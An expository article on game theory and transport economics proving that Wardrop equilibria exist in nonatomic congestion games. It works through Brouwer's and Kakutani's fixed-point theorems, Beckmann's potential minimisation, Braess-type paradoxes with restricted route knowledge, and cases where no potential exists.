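# Existence of Wardrop and Nash Equilibria in Nonatomic Congestion Games

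## What a Wardrop equilibrium is and why its existence needs proof

A nonatomic congestion game models a very large population whose members compete for shared resources. The standard application is road traffic, where each driver chooses a route and roads slow down as traffic on them grows. The drivers' combined choices determine how long every journey takes, but no single driver has enough weight to change the time on any road. The game is called "nonatomic" because the players form a continuum, like the points of a line segment, and each player has weight zero. A Wardrop equilibrium is a pattern of traffic in which no driver can save time by changing route. Correa and Stier-Moses explain in *Wardrop Equilibria* (2010) that transport planners use these equilibria to predict what commuters will do, and so to decide where to add capacity or how high to set a toll.

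Such predictions assume that an equilibrium exists, but the definition does not guarantee one. For some well-defined delays, no traffic pattern satisfies the definition. Existence therefore has to be proved, and which theorem suffices depends on the assumptions about the drivers and the roads.

### Roads, routes and flows

The basic model starts from a network of one-way roads. A route is a path of roads from an origin to a destination. The basic model groups all drivers with the same origin and destination into one class. Each class k has a fixed demand dₖ, the amount of traffic it sends per unit of time, and a finite set Rₖ of routes its members may take. All classes experience the same delay on the same road.

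A route flow h assigns an amount of traffic hᵣ ≥ 0 to every route r, and the amounts must add up to the demand of each class:

Σ hᵣ = dₖ, summing over the routes r in Rₖ.

(If two classes can take the same path, count it as two routes, one for each class, so that hᵣ always refers to a single class.) The route flow determines the road flow. The traffic fₐ on road a is the sum of hᵣ over all routes that contain a. Road a then has a cost tₐ(fₐ), usually a travel time, where the cost function tₐ is nonnegative, continuous and nondecreasing. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its roads:

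cᵣ(h) = Σ tₐ(fₐ), summing over the roads a in r.

Adding up costs in this way is natural for travel times, but less so for drivers who dislike uncertain journeys or trade time against tolls. Correa and Stier-Moses mention nonadditive models that handle such cases.

These formulas treat demand as perfectly divisible, so hᵣ need not be a whole number of cars. Cominetti, in his lecture *Non-Atomic Routing Games* (2020), motivates this idealisation by the difficulty of computing with many separate players. His example is Santiago, where the morning peak has about 500,000 car trips between 29,000 origin-destination pairs, on a network of 7,636 road links. That is only about 17 trips per pair, so a single driver is hardly negligible within a class. But the model needs each driver to be negligible only on the roads, where traffic from many classes mixes, which is much easier to accept.

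The running example is a network with two roads from a single origin to a single destination, carrying one unit of traffic. A share x of the traffic takes road 1, which has cost x, and the remaining 1 − x takes road 2, which has cost 1/2 however many drivers use it. Each road is a complete route, so route flows and road flows are the same, and x determines them all.

### Wardrop's condition

In 1952 Wardrop, in *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research*, proposed two criteria for predicting how traffic divides among alternative routes. Under the first, journey times are equal on all the routes in use and lower than the time a single vehicle would need on any other route. Wardrop thought this the likelier outcome in practice, since traffic might settle into a state in which no driver can shorten the journey by switching. The modern form of the condition is an inequality. A flow h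 is a Wardrop equilibrium if, for every class k and every two routes r and s in Rₖ,

hᵣ > 0 implies cᵣ(h) ≤ cₛ(h).

If a class uses two routes, the inequality applies in both directions, so their costs are equal. Routes the class does not use may cost the same or more.

In the running example, only x = 1/2 satisfies the condition, and both roads then cost 1/2. If x is below 1/2, road 2 carries traffic although road 1 is quicker, and if x is above 1/2, road 1 carries traffic although road 2 is quicker.

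Wardrop's second criterion, unlike equilibrium, requires the average journey time to be as small as possible. In the example, the average is x·x + (1 − x)/2, which is smallest at x = 1/4, where it equals 7/16. At the equilibrium it is 1/2. The split at x = 1/4 is not stable, because three quarters of the drivers would spend 1/2 on road 2 while road 1 takes only 1/4. Proving that a Wardrop equilibrium exists therefore does not show that it minimizes the average journey time.

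With several classes, the equality of costs holds only within each class. Cominetti gives a small network in which two classes, each with demand 1, can share a central road that costs x when its total flow is x. Class 1 also has a private road that costs 2, and class 2 has one that costs 1.8. In equilibrium, all of class 1 and 0.8 of class 2 take the central road, which brings its cost to 1.8, and the other 0.2 of class 2 takes its private road. Cominetti leaves the case where both demands double as an exercise. In that case, all of class 1 takes the central road at a cost of 2, and all of class 2 takes its private road at a cost of 1.8.

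The doubled example also shows why the modern inequality is weak. For class 1, the road it uses and the empty alternative both have cost 2. Wardrop's original wording requires times on used routes to be strictly "less than those which would be experienced by a single vehicle" on an unused route. Read literally, that condition would leave this ordinary network without an equilibrium.

### Nash equilibrium when each driver has zero weight

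A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for every player such that no player gains by changing strategy alone. With finitely many drivers this is not quite Wardrop's condition. Put n drivers of weight 1/n into the running example. A driver on road 2 who considers road 1 has to reckon with the traffic that the move itself adds, and so compares 1/2 with x + 1/n. A driver on road 1 compares x with 1/2. Nobody wants to move when

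x ≤ 1/2 ≤ x + 1/n.

With ten drivers, this holds both when four take road 1 and when five do. As n grows, the interval of possible values of x narrows towards 1/2.

With a continuum of drivers, the correction term vanishes. A single driver who changes route leaves the flow h unchanged, so the comparison is between cᵣ(h) and cₛ(h) at the same h, as in Wardrop's inequality. Because a set of drivers with total weight zero can take any routes without affecting the flow, game theorists require only that almost every driver be on a minimum-cost route, in a strategy profile that assigns routes to drivers by a measurable rule. Under this definition, Wardrop and Nash equilibria coincide, and *PPAD-membership for Problems with Exact Rational Solutions* (2023) identifies them in this way for classes that each represent a continuum of players.

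Correa and Stier-Moses credit Charnes and Cooper with first noticing the connection. Haurie and Marcotte later proved that Nash equilibria of network games with finitely many players converge to a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players increases. The narrowing interval in the example is a small instance of this convergence.

### Where the difficulty lies

For routes that share no roads, Wardrop could solve the problem outright. He took the journey time on route i to be bᵢ/(1 − qᵢ/pᵢ), where qᵢ is the flow added to the route, bᵢ the time when that flow is zero, and pᵢ the added flow at which the formula would give an infinite time. If all the routes in use have the common time t, then inverting the formula gives

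qᵢ = pᵢ(1 − bᵢ/t)

on each route with bᵢ below t, and zero on the others. Suppose two routes take 10 and 15 minutes when empty, with pᵢ = 300 vehicles an hour on both. A common time of 20 minutes corresponds to flows of 150 and 75, hence to a total demand of 225. A common time of 15 minutes corresponds to 100 vehicles on the quicker route and none on the slower. The total demand rises continuously with t, so for any given demand (below the sum of the pᵢ) one can read off the right t, and with it the equilibrium.

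The method requires each route's journey time to be a function of that route's flow alone. In a network, routes overlap, so the time on one route also depends on the traffic of every other route that shares a road with it, and the journey times can no longer be inverted route by route. Wardrop wrote that the theoretical problem "becomes very complicated" for a network and suggested that the same two criteria would apply, but he did not take the analysis further. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten proved existence in 1956 by minimising a potential, a single function of the flow whose minimisers are equilibria.

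An equilibrium may not exist if travel times are discontinuous, and even when one exists, drivers who keep switching to the quicker road may never reach it. Two variations on the running example show this. In the first, road 1 has travel time 0 while fewer than half the drivers use it and 1 otherwise. If x is below 1/2, the drivers on road 2 have travel time 1/2 and could switch to a road with travel time 0. If x is 1/2 or above, the drivers on road 1 have travel time 1 and could switch to a road with travel time 1/2. No value of x therefore satisfies Wardrop's condition. The second variation restores the original travel times, but each morning every driver picks the road that was quicker the day before. If x = 0.3 on the first day, road 1 is quicker, so everyone takes it on the second. Its travel time is then 1, so everyone takes road 2 on the third day and returns to road 1 on the fourth.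 The traffic never settles, although an equilibrium exists, so a proof of existence cannot rely on these daily adjustments coming to a stop.

### The best reply and its fixed point

The route switching in the mornings just described is still useful for describing an equilibrium. The lecture notes *Fixed Points and Variational Inequalities*, from a course on traffic network equilibrium, present an equilibrium as a flow that the process of route switching maps to itself. Such a flow is called a fixed point of the map, and theorems about fixed points do not require that repeated switching ever reach it.

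We use the best reply as the map. Each share x determines the costs of the two roads, and B(x) is the set of shares that could result if every driver picked a cheapest road with those costs held fixed. If x is below 1/2, road 1 is cheaper, so B(x) contains only 1. If x is above 1/2, road 2 is cheaper, so B(x) contains only 0. At x = 1/2 the roads cost the same, so drivers may divide between them in any proportion, and B(1/2) is the whole interval from 0 to 1. B is called a correspondence because it assigns a set of shares to each x.

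The graph of B fits in a unit square, with x along the bottom and the reply up the side. It starts at the top left corner, runs level at height 1 to x = 1/2, drops straight down to the bottom edge, and follows that edge to the right-hand corner. The diagonal, where the reply equals x, meets the graph once, in the middle of the vertical piece. So x = 1/2 belongs to B(1/2), and no other x belongs to its own B(x). This fixed point is the Wardrop equilibrium because x belongs to B(x) exactly when the traffic described by x is already on the lowest-cost roads at the costs that x creates.

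Suppose next that at x = 1/2 the population could reply only as a block, with everyone on road 1 or everyone on road 2. The vertical piece of the graph would shrink to its two end points, and the diagonal would pass between them. Neither reply would reproduce the flow x = 1/2, so there would be no fixed point. The equilibrium exists because indifferent drivers can choose different roads. Half can take road 1 and half road 2, without any driver choosing at random.

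### Brouwer's theorem

The oldest general tool for finding fixed points is Brouwer's theorem:

*Let X be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a finite-dimensional Euclidean space, and let g be a continuous function from X to X. Then X contains a point x with g(x) = x.*

X is the set of feasible route flows, those that are nonnegative and meet every demand. It is nonempty as long as every class with positive demand has at least one route. X is compact, meaning closed and bounded. It is bounded because no route can carry more than its class's demand, and closed because a limit of feasible flows is feasible. X is also convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, because any weighted average of two feasible flows is feasible. For two parallel routes X is a line segment, and for three it is a triangle.

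Each of these conditions is needed. On the interval from 0 to 1 with its end points removed, the function that halves every number is continuous but has no fixed point, because the only possible one, 0, is excluded. On the entire real line, which is closed but unbounded, adding 1 moves every point. A circle is compact but not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it. Continuity means that small changes in x produce small changes in g(x). On a closed interval, the graph of g starts on or above the diagonal at the left end and finishes on or below it at the right, so if g is continuous, its graph must meet the diagonal somewhere. A function that jumps can go from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it.

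Best replies can be discontinuous. In the running example, the best reply is 1 just to the left of x = 1/2 and 0 just to the right, so no choice of a single reply at 1/2 turns B into a continuous function. Choosing 1/2 as the reply there would give the function a fixed point, but Brouwer's theorem would still not apply because the function would still be discontinuous, and making that choice would require already knowing the equilibrium.

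### Kakutani's theorem

Kakutani, in *A Generalization of Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* (1941), replaced the function by a correspondence:

*Let X be a nonempty, compact and convex subset of a finite-dimensional Euclidean space. Let F assign to every x in X a nonempty and convex subset F(x) of X, and let F have a closed graph. Then X contains a point x that belongs to F(x).*

X must satisfy the same conditions as in Brouwer's theorem. Kakutani first proved the result for a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to any dimension, and then extended it to every bounded, closed and convex set. Traffic models need this extension once two classes each have more than one route. With two routes per class, for example, the set of feasible flows is a square, which is not a simplex. If every F(x) contains a single point, a closed graph is equivalent to continuity, so Brouwer's theorem is a special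 case.

F has convex values, meaning that if two replies belong to F(x), so does every mixture of them. This holds for a class of drivers because if two ways of dividing the class put traffic only on the best routes, so does every weighted average of the two.

The map F has a closed graph if, whenever flows x₁, x₂, x₃, … converge to x and replies yₙ in F(xₙ) converge to y, the limit y belongs to F(x). Continuous costs ensure this for best replies, because if route r costs no more than route s at every xₙ, it costs no more at x either.

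In the running example, the two conditions force the graph of B to have a vertical piece at 1/2. The replies just to the left of 1/2 are all 1, so a closed graph requires B(1/2) to contain 1. The replies just to the right are all 0, so B(1/2) must also contain 0. Convexity then requires it to contain every point in between. The table shows what happens to the fixed point under other choices of B(1/2), with the replies elsewhere unchanged.

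| Replies allowed at x = 1/2 | Convex values | Closed graph | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on road 1 | yes | no | none |
| Everyone on road 1, or everyone on road 2 | no | yes | none |
| Any share strictly between 0 and 1 | yes | no | x = 1/2 |
| Any share from 0 to 1 | yes | yes | x = 1/2 |

The third row shows that Kakutani's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a correspondence can violate them and still have a fixed point.

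Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950), used Kakutani's theorem in this way for games with finitely many players. His mapping sends each combination of strategies to the set of combinations that are best replies to it. These sets are convex, and the mapping's graph is closed because payoffs are continuous, so by Kakutani's theorem the mapping has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium. The sets are convex because players can randomise between equally good strategies. In a nonatomic game, convexity can come instead from dividing the population between equally good strategies, with each driver making a definite choice.

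Set-valued maps are worth introducing even though x = 1/2 is the only awkward point, because that point is the equilibrium. The same difficulty arises at any equilibrium where a class uses two or more routes. Those routes have the same cost, so the class has many best replies to the equilibrium flow. Congestion tends to produce such equilibria because it drives traffic off the route that everyone would otherwise take.

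Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point but doesn't determine how many there are. *Selfish routing games with priority lanes* (Li, Skopalik and Uetz, 2026) gives an example in which, unlike on the two roads, every split of the traffic can be an equilibrium. Drivers on a single road may pay a fee ω to go ahead of those who do not pay, and the delay grows with traffic at a constant rate a. With total traffic r, not paying costs a driver ar/2 − ω more than paying, however the traffic splits between the two groups. Nobody pays if r is below 2ω/a, everybody pays if r is above it, and every split is an equilibrium if the two are equal. Li and colleagues prove existence for networks of such roads by checking that the best reply satisfies Kakutani's conditions, because they saw no straightforward way to get an equilibrium from the potential.

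*Fixed Points and Variational Inequalities* uses a map that shifts traffic more gradually than the best reply, by an amount that depends on the cost differences. In the two-road example, it halves the distance between x and 1/2 each day. This map is continuous, so Brouwer's theorem is enough to show that it has a fixed point. The proof must also show that the map's fixed points are Wardrop equilibria, whereas for the best reply this is true by definition.

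## Existence by minimisation when drivers share delays but not routes

If every road delays all its users equally, we can prove that an equilibrium exists without a fixed-point theorem. The equilibria are exactly the minimisers of a certain function of the flow, and elementary analysis shows that this function has a minimum. The argument still works when drivers have different routes available. For example, a lorry has to avoid a weak bridge, residents may enter a street closed to through traffic, and a commuter without a navigation app may know only two of the ten ways to work.

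This section still uses the basic model, in which each road a has one continuous, nondecreasing cost function tₐ and each class k has a finite route set Rₖ. Drivers with the same origin and destination now belong to different classes if their route sets differ.

### The potential

The potential of a route flow h is

Φ(h) = Σ ∫ tₐ(z) dz, with z running from 0 to fₐ, summing over all roads a.

Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten introduced this kind of function in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, a 1955 RAND report that became a book the following year. If the traffic on a road arrived a little at a time, and each new portion had the travel time it found on arrival, regardless of later traffic, the integral would be the total travel time on the road. The actual total, fₐ·tₐ(fₐ), is larger because every driver experiences the final delay.

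In the running example, where a share x takes road 1 with delay x and the rest take road 2 with delay 1/2, the potential is x²/2 + (1 − x)/2. Its derivative is x − 1/2, so the minimum is at the equilibrium x = 1/2, whereas the average journey time is smallest at x = 1/4. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* (Masiha, Elahi and colleagues, 2026) treats the same two roads with an arbitrary constant θ in place of 1/2. The minimum is then at x = θ for θ between 0 and 1, and for larger θ everyone takes road 1.

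*Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) shows with a short calculation why this works in any network. Extra traffic on route r adds to the flow on each road in r and on no other road. The derivative of Φ with respect to hᵣ is therefore the sum of tₐ(fₐ) over the roads in r, which is the route cost cᵣ(h). If a small amount of traffic moves from route r to route s, Φ changes at the rate cₛ(h) − cᵣ(h), so it falls exactly when s is quicker than r.

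The potential Φ is a mathematical device, and no driver tries to minimise it. Beckmann and McGuire (1955), in *The Determination of Traffic in a Road Network*, outline the model verbally: each road user minimises his own cost and treats traffic conditions as unaffected by his choice. They set aside large trucking firms and the armed forces, which are big enough to notice their own effect. The potential's inventors knew of a precedent in mechanics, and Boyce, Mahmassani and Nagurney (2004), in *A Retrospective on Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten's Studies in the Economics of Transportation*, quote the inventors' remark that equilibria there "may be regarded as solutions to certain extremum problems". The retrospective also points out that the 1956 book formulated the problem for demand that falls as journeys get slower, and discussed fixed demand without formulating it mathematically. Jorgensen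 proposed an optimisation for fixed demand in a 1963 master's thesis, apparently without knowing the book.

### Minimisers and equilibria are the same flows

The proof has three steps.

Φ attains a minimum on the set X of feasible route flows because a continuous function on a nonempty compact set attains its minimum (Weierstrass's theorem). As before, X is compact and nonempty. Φ is continuous because each road flow depends continuously on h and each integral depends continuously on the road flow.

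*Every minimiser is an equilibrium.* Suppose that h minimises Φ but is not an equilibrium. Then some class k has traffic on a route r although another route s in Rₖ costs less. Move an amount ε of that traffic from r to s. The new flow is feasible, since both routes belong to class k and hᵣ is positive. For small ε, Φ changes by approximately ε(cₛ(h) − cᵣ(h)), which is negative. This contradicts the assumption that h minimises Φ.

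*Every equilibrium is a minimiser.* Let h be an equilibrium with road flows fₐ, and let h′ be any other feasible flow, with road flows f′ₐ. Because tₐ is nondecreasing, its integral from fₐ to f′ₐ is at least tₐ(fₐ)(f′ₐ − fₐ), whichever of the two flows is larger. Adding up over the roads, and then regrouping the sum by routes, gives

Φ(h′) − Φ(h) ≥ Σ tₐ(fₐ)(f′ₐ − fₐ) = Σ cᵣ(h)(h′ᵣ − hᵣ).

The last sum is the total cost of h′ minus the total cost of h, with each route's cost fixed at its value under h. Under h, each class uses only its minimum-cost routes, so h′ cannot have a lower total cost than h. The sum is therefore nonnegative, and Φ(h′) ≥ Φ(h).

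The second step of the argument needs the cost functions to be continuous. In the earlier example without an equilibrium, road 1 costs 0 while fewer than half the drivers use it and 1 otherwise. The potential is still continuous and has its minimum at x = 1/2. But it has a kink there, so its slope no longer gives the cost difference between the roads, and the minimiser is not an equilibrium.

Only the third step uses monotonicity, and Correa and Stier-Moses note that minimisers are still equilibria without it. Suppose road 1 has delay 1 − x, so that it gets quicker with use, while road 2 still has delay 1/2. The potential is then 1/2 + x(1 − x)/2, which is smallest at x = 0 and x = 1. Both are equilibria, because road 1 is slower than road 2 when empty and faster when full. The two delays are equal at x = 1/2, so this is also an equilibrium, but minimisation misses it because the potential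 has its maximum there.

### Restricted routes shrink the feasible set

The route sets Rₖ determine which flows are feasible but do not appear in the formula for Φ. Removing route r from a class adds the condition hᵣ = 0. The flows that satisfy it form a smaller set that is still closed, bounded and convex, and is nonempty as long as the class has another route. The proof needs no change because its second step moves traffic only between routes that the same class may use, and its third step compares an equilibrium only with other feasible flows.

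Restricting drivers' routes cannot lower the minimum of Φ, because a smaller set cannot contain a lower minimum, but it can make journeys faster, as Braess's paradox shows. Roads lead from A to D through B and through C. Let A→B and C→D each take time x when they carry x units of traffic, and let B→D and A→C each take time 1. One unit of traffic splits evenly between the two routes, and every journey takes 1.5. Now open a road from B to C that takes no time. In the new equilibrium everyone drives A→B→C→D and every journey takes 2, although the minimum of Φ has fallen from 1.25 to 1. *On Information Controls* (2026) treats the same example as one of disclosure, in which the road from B to C was always there and the drivers have only now found out about it.

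### Why every equilibrium has the same road costs

Let h and h′ both be equilibria. The third step of the proof showed that Σ tₐ(fₐ)(f′ₐ − fₐ) is nonnegative, and exchanging the two flows shows the same for Σ tₐ(f′ₐ)(fₐ − f′ₐ). Add the two inequalities:

Σ (tₐ(fₐ) − tₐ(f′ₐ))(f′ₐ − fₐ) ≥ 0.

But no term of this sum is positive, because a nondecreasing delay cannot be higher at the smaller of two flows. Every term is therefore zero, so tₐ(fₐ) = tₐ(f′ₐ) on every road.

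Route costs are sums of road costs, so they are also the same in both equilibria, as is the cost of the cheapest route in each Rₖ. Each class therefore has the same travel time in every equilibrium, though this time may differ between classes. A planner can predict travel times without knowing which equilibrium will occur. The argument relies on all classes sharing the same cost functions. If each class has its own, there can be several equilibria with different travel times.

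Road flows may differ between equilibria. If two parallel roads both have delay 1/2 whatever their traffic, every split is an equilibrium. If delays strictly increase with traffic, the road flows are unique, because a road with the same delay in two equilibria must carry the same flow in both. The route flows may still differ. Suppose two identical pairs of parallel roads are placed one after the other, and each road has delay x when it carries traffic x. In equilibrium, half the traffic takes each road, but the drivers on the left road at the first stage can all stay left at the second, all cross to the right, or divide between the two.

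### Drivers who do not know every road

*Informational Braess' Paradox* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2016) applies the model to drivers with different knowledge, such as those with and without a route guidance service. Class i knows a set of roads Eᵢ, and its route set consists of all routes from its origin to its destination that use only those roads. An information-constrained Wardrop equilibrium is a flow in which each class uses only the fastest of the routes it knows. This is the equilibrium condition used above, but the route sets are limited by what drivers know rather than by what they are allowed to use. The paper uses the potential to prove that an equilibrium exists and that the equilibrium road delays are unique. Its proof uses the first-order conditions of the minimisation instead of shifting traffic by ε. In these conditions, the multiplier on the demand of class i is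 that class's equilibrium travel time.

One of their examples illustrates the restriction. The network has a main connection and a detour. The main connection starts with a choice between two parallel roads with costs x and 1 + x, continues over a single road with cost x, and ends with another choice between roads with costs x and 1 + x. The detour is a road with cost x followed by one with cost 1 + x. These are their cost functions with the parameter a set to 1. Drivers in class 1 have total demand s and know every road, while those in class 2 have total demand 1 − s and know only the detour.

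On the main connection, drivers always prefer the roads that cost x, because the alternatives cost at least 1 and x never exceeds 1. If y is the traffic on the main connection, a journey there costs 3y, and a journey on the detour costs 1 + 2(1 − y). The potential is

3y²/2 + (1 − y) + (1 − y)²,

with derivative 5y − 3, so it would be smallest at y = 0.6. But only class 1 can use the main connection, so y cannot exceed s.

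If s = 0.5, all of class 1 takes the main connection at a cost of 1.5, and class 2 takes the detour at a cost of 2. Class 2 would gain by switching but does not know the main connection, so the limit on its routes binds. If s = 0.8, a mass of 0.6 from class 1 takes the main connection and the remaining 0.2 joins class 2 on the detour. Both routes then cost 1.8, so the limit has no effect. Two classes that use a common route always have equal costs in equilibrium, because that route must be among the cheapest that each class knows.

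If knowledge of the main connection spreads in this example, so that s rises from 0.5 to 0.8, travel time falls from 2 to 1.8 both for the drivers who learn of the connection and for those who remain unaware of it. Travel time rises from 1.5 to 1.8 for the drivers who already knew, and the average rises slightly, from 1.75 to 1.8.

### When learning of more roads hurts the learners

In that example, the drivers who learn of additional roads at least gain. Acemoglu and colleagues ask when such drivers are certain to gain. They define the informational Braess paradox as a case in which one class learns of additional roads, all other classes' knowledge stays the same, and the travel time of the class that learned strictly increases.

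A network is linearly independent if every route contains at least one road that no other route uses. Parallel roads are the simplest case. For a single origin and destination, on a network whose roads carry traffic both ways, the paradox is impossible whatever the costs, demands and initial knowledge if and only if the network consists of linearly independent networks joined end to end.

For parallel roads, the proof is a short argument by contradiction. Suppose the class that learns ends up worse off, and call a road slower if its delay has risen. Every class whose delay has risen had all its traffic on slower roads before, since otherwise it could have stayed on a road whose delay has not risen. The remaining classes have no traffic on slower roads afterwards, for a similar reason. So the slower roads together carry no more traffic than before. But each of them must carry more, because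 its delay has risen, and this is a contradiction. Most of the general proof is devoted to a lemma that extends the comparison to linearly independent networks, where routes can share roads.

The following example shows what goes wrong in a network outside the safe family. Roads 1 and 2 lead from the origin to a junction, roads 3 and 4 lead from the junction to the destination, and road 5 goes directly from origin to destination. If x is the traffic on a road, the costs of roads 1 to 5 are x/2, x + 3/4, 4x/3, 2 and x, respectively. Class 1 has demand 3.25 and knows roads 2, 3 and 5. Class 2 has demand 1 and knows roads 1, 4 and 5. In equilibrium, all of class 2 takes roads 1 and 4, while 0.75 of class 1 takes roads 2 and 3 and the other 2.5 takes road 5. Every journey costs 2.5.

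Then class 1 learns of road 1. It stops using road 2 and sends 1.5 units of traffic over roads 1 and 3. The extra traffic on road 1 slows class 2, which switches from its old route to road 5, where the rest of class 1 is still driving. Every journey now has a delay of 2.75.

Acemoglu and colleagues remark that few real road networks belong to the safe family, and conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. They prove that each of the other networks can have delays that produce the paradox, but leave open how likely such delays are. The safe family is larger if only one class lacks information and that class learns everything at once. The paradox is then impossible exactly on series-parallel networks, those in which no two routes pass through a road in opposite directions. The five-road network above is series-parallel, and the paradox occurs in that example only because both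 classes lack some information.

For networks with several origins and destinations, Acemoglu and colleagues found a sufficient condition and asked for one that is also necessary. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) give one in *When does additional information lead to longer travel time in multi-origin-destination networks?* Their condition requires the network of each origin-destination pair to belong to the safe family. Two such networks may overlap only in whole blocks, where a block is a piece that stays connected when any one junction closes. Each shared block must either have the same entrance and exit for both pairs or be a simple cycle of roads. The cycles were the difficult part, and Chen and colleagues report irreparable flaws in an earlier proof by Roman and Turrini.

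These results concern only the drivers who learn of new routes. In *Endogenous Information in Routing Games*, Alqithami (2026) considers total travel time instead, and by that measure almost no network is safe. On every network with at least two routes, there are delay functions for which some enlargement of the drivers' menus of routes increases the total. For example, suppose one of two parallel roads always takes time 1 and the other takes time x, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. If everyone knows both roads, all take the second, and their travel time is 1. If half the drivers forget the second road, they take the first in time 1, while the other half take the second in time 1/2, so the average is 3/4. When the forgetful half learn of the second road again, their travel time stays at 1, in line with the theorem for parallel roads, but the other half's rises from 1/2 to 1.

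### Restricting roads and restricting routes

Acemoglu and colleagues describe each class by the roads it knows. The potential argument is more general, because Rₖ can be any nonempty list of routes. Aashtiani and Magnanti (1980) note in a footnote to *Equilibria on a Congested Transportation Network* that a class allowed to use certain roads can use every route made up of them, while an arbitrary list may leave out some routes made up of the roads it uses.

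An ordinary turn ban cannot be described by a list of permitted roads. Suppose roads 1 and 2 lead into a junction and roads 3 and 4 lead out, and traffic from road 1 may continue only on road 3, and traffic from road 2 only on road 4. The permitted routes, 1–3 and 2–4, together use all four roads, so the list would have to include all four, but it would then also allow the banned routes 1–4 and 2–3.

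The difference can change the equilibrium. Let roads 1 and 4 have delay x and roads 2 and 3 have delay 1, with one unit of traffic. Under the turn ban, half the drivers take each permitted route, with a delay of 1.5. Without the ban, everyone drives 1–4, with a delay of 2. This is Braess's example again, with B and C merged into one junction. But this network, two pairs of parallel roads in a chain, belongs to the safe family, so learning of a new *road* could never hurt the learners here, although learning of a new *route* can. The proof of the theorem treats each link of the chain separately, which is valid only if drivers can combine any way through the first part with any way through the second.

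How the restriction is described also affects computation. Masiha and colleagues find the equilibrium by the Frank–Wolfe method, which repeatedly finds the strategy with the least delay under current traffic and shifts some traffic to it. If the restriction is a set of permitted roads, one can delete the other roads and run an ordinary shortest-path algorithm. If it is an arbitrary list of strategies, there is no such shortcut in general. Masiha and colleagues allow strategies to be any family of sets of roads, including round trips through prescribed places, and for some of these families even finding one strategy with the least delay is hard.

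### Prohibitive costs in place of forbidden roads

Another way to represent a restriction is to keep the road but make its cost prohibitive. Acemoglu and colleagues observe that their model is the special case of a game with class-specific costs in which road a has its usual cost for class i if a is in Eᵢ and infinite cost otherwise. Infinite costs are awkward in a proof that relies on continuity, but adding a large finite cost has the same effect.

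To choose the surcharge M, let D be the total demand of all classes. No road carries more than D, so a permitted route never costs more than the sum of tₐ(D) over its roads. Let M exceed the smallest such sum among the permitted routes of class k. A route with a forbidden road then costs class k at least M, which is more than some permitted route costs under any flow. No equilibrium therefore puts class k on a forbidden road, so the equilibria of the game with surcharges are exactly those of the game with restrictions.

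This bound is sufficient but often larger than necessary. In the example with the detour and s = 0.5, it requires a surcharge above 3, the cost of the detour if everyone used it. At the equilibrium, class 2 has a cost of 2 and the main connection costs 1.5, so any surcharge of at least 0.5 keeps class 2 off the main connection. With a surcharge of only 0.2, some of class 2 would switch to it. Its traffic would rise to 0.56, and the costs would be 1.68 for class 1 and 1.88 for class 2.

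A potential still exists when surcharges give different classes different costs on the same road. If class k pays a fixed surcharge mᵣ on route r, we add mᵣhᵣ to Φ for each such route. The derivative with respect to hᵣ is then cᵣ(h) + mᵣ, the full cost of route r to class k, and the proofs of existence and of unique road costs still work.

Representing a ban on a whole route requires a surcharge on the route itself, because surcharges on individual roads may not be enough. In the example with the turn ban, suppose the four roads had surcharges m₁ to m₄. The permitted routes 1–3 and 2–4 must each have a total surcharge of zero, so all four numbers add up to zero. The forbidden routes 1–4 and 2–3 must each have a positive total, so the same four numbers add up to more than zero, which is a contradiction.

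Alqithami uses a softer version, in which memory or an app's ranking gives each route a positive weight w. Drivers choose a route with probability proportional to w·exp(−βc), where c is the route's cost and β measures how sharply drivers respond to costs. The weight acts like a surcharge of −(log w)/β. With β = 1, a weight of 0.01 against 1 for the other routes corresponds to a surcharge of about 4.6. Since the weights are positive, every route keeps some chance of being chosen. The potential also has an extra term that makes it strictly convex, so even the route flows are unique.

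### What breaks the potential

The method requires a function whose derivatives are the route costs. Second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation, so an extra driver of class 1 must change the costs of class 2 by the same amount as an extra driver of class 2 changes the costs of class 1. This condition holds when all drivers share the same delays, and it still holds with fixed surcharges because they do not vary with traffic.

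This symmetry sometimes fails only because of the choice of units. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions* (Farokhi, Krichene and colleagues, 2013) cites a survey of Stockholm drivers, who valued a minute at 0.98 kronor on commuting trips, 3.30 on business trips and 0.19 on other trips. An extra car therefore costs a business traveller more than three times as much money as it costs a commuter, and the symmetry fails. The symmetry is restored if delay is measured in minutes, because the car delays both drivers equally. A toll of 10 kronor then becomes a fixed surcharge of about 10 minutes for the commuter and 3 for the business traveller. Changing the units doesn't change which routes each driver prefers, so minimising the potential in minutes gives the equilibrium.

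Other asymmetries can break the symmetry condition. Farokhi and colleagues consider trucks that save fuel by driving close behind one another. The condition holds if the saving depends only on the number of trucks, but fails if cars get between the trucks and spoil the saving, because cars then impose a cost on trucks that trucks do not impose on cars. It also fails at a junction where traffic on the main road delays the side road but not the reverse. According to Correa and Stier-Moses, a potential still exists when two roads interact if each affects the other equally. Aashtiani and Magnanti combine several extensions in one model and obtain its equilibrium from Brouwer's theorem. Of these extensions, only limited route choice leaves the usual minimisation intact.

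No potential exists in the following example. Classes A and B, each with demand 1, choose between road 1 and road 2, which has a constant cost of 1/2. Class A has priority on road 1, so when x of class A and y of class B use it, a journey costs x for class A and x + y for class B. If a potential existed, its changes would sum to zero as traffic moved on to road 1 and off again, because the flow would end where it started. The contributions of road 2 cancel over the round trip, so only road 1 counts. The potential rises by 1/2 when class A joins the empty road and by 3/2 when class B joins as well. It then falls by 1/2 when class A leaves, because class B does not delay class A, and by another 1/2 when class B leaves. The net change is 1, which is a contradiction. Changing the units in which class B measures its costs would rescale this discrepancy but not remove it. The priority lanes of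 Li and colleagues have the same asymmetry, since drivers who do not pay wait for those who do.

The game with classes A and B still has an equilibrium, in which half of class A takes road 1 and everyone else takes road 2. Every driver has a delay of 1/2, and a class B driver who switched to road 1 would also have a delay of 1/2.

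## Existence from Kakutani's theorem when classes have different costs

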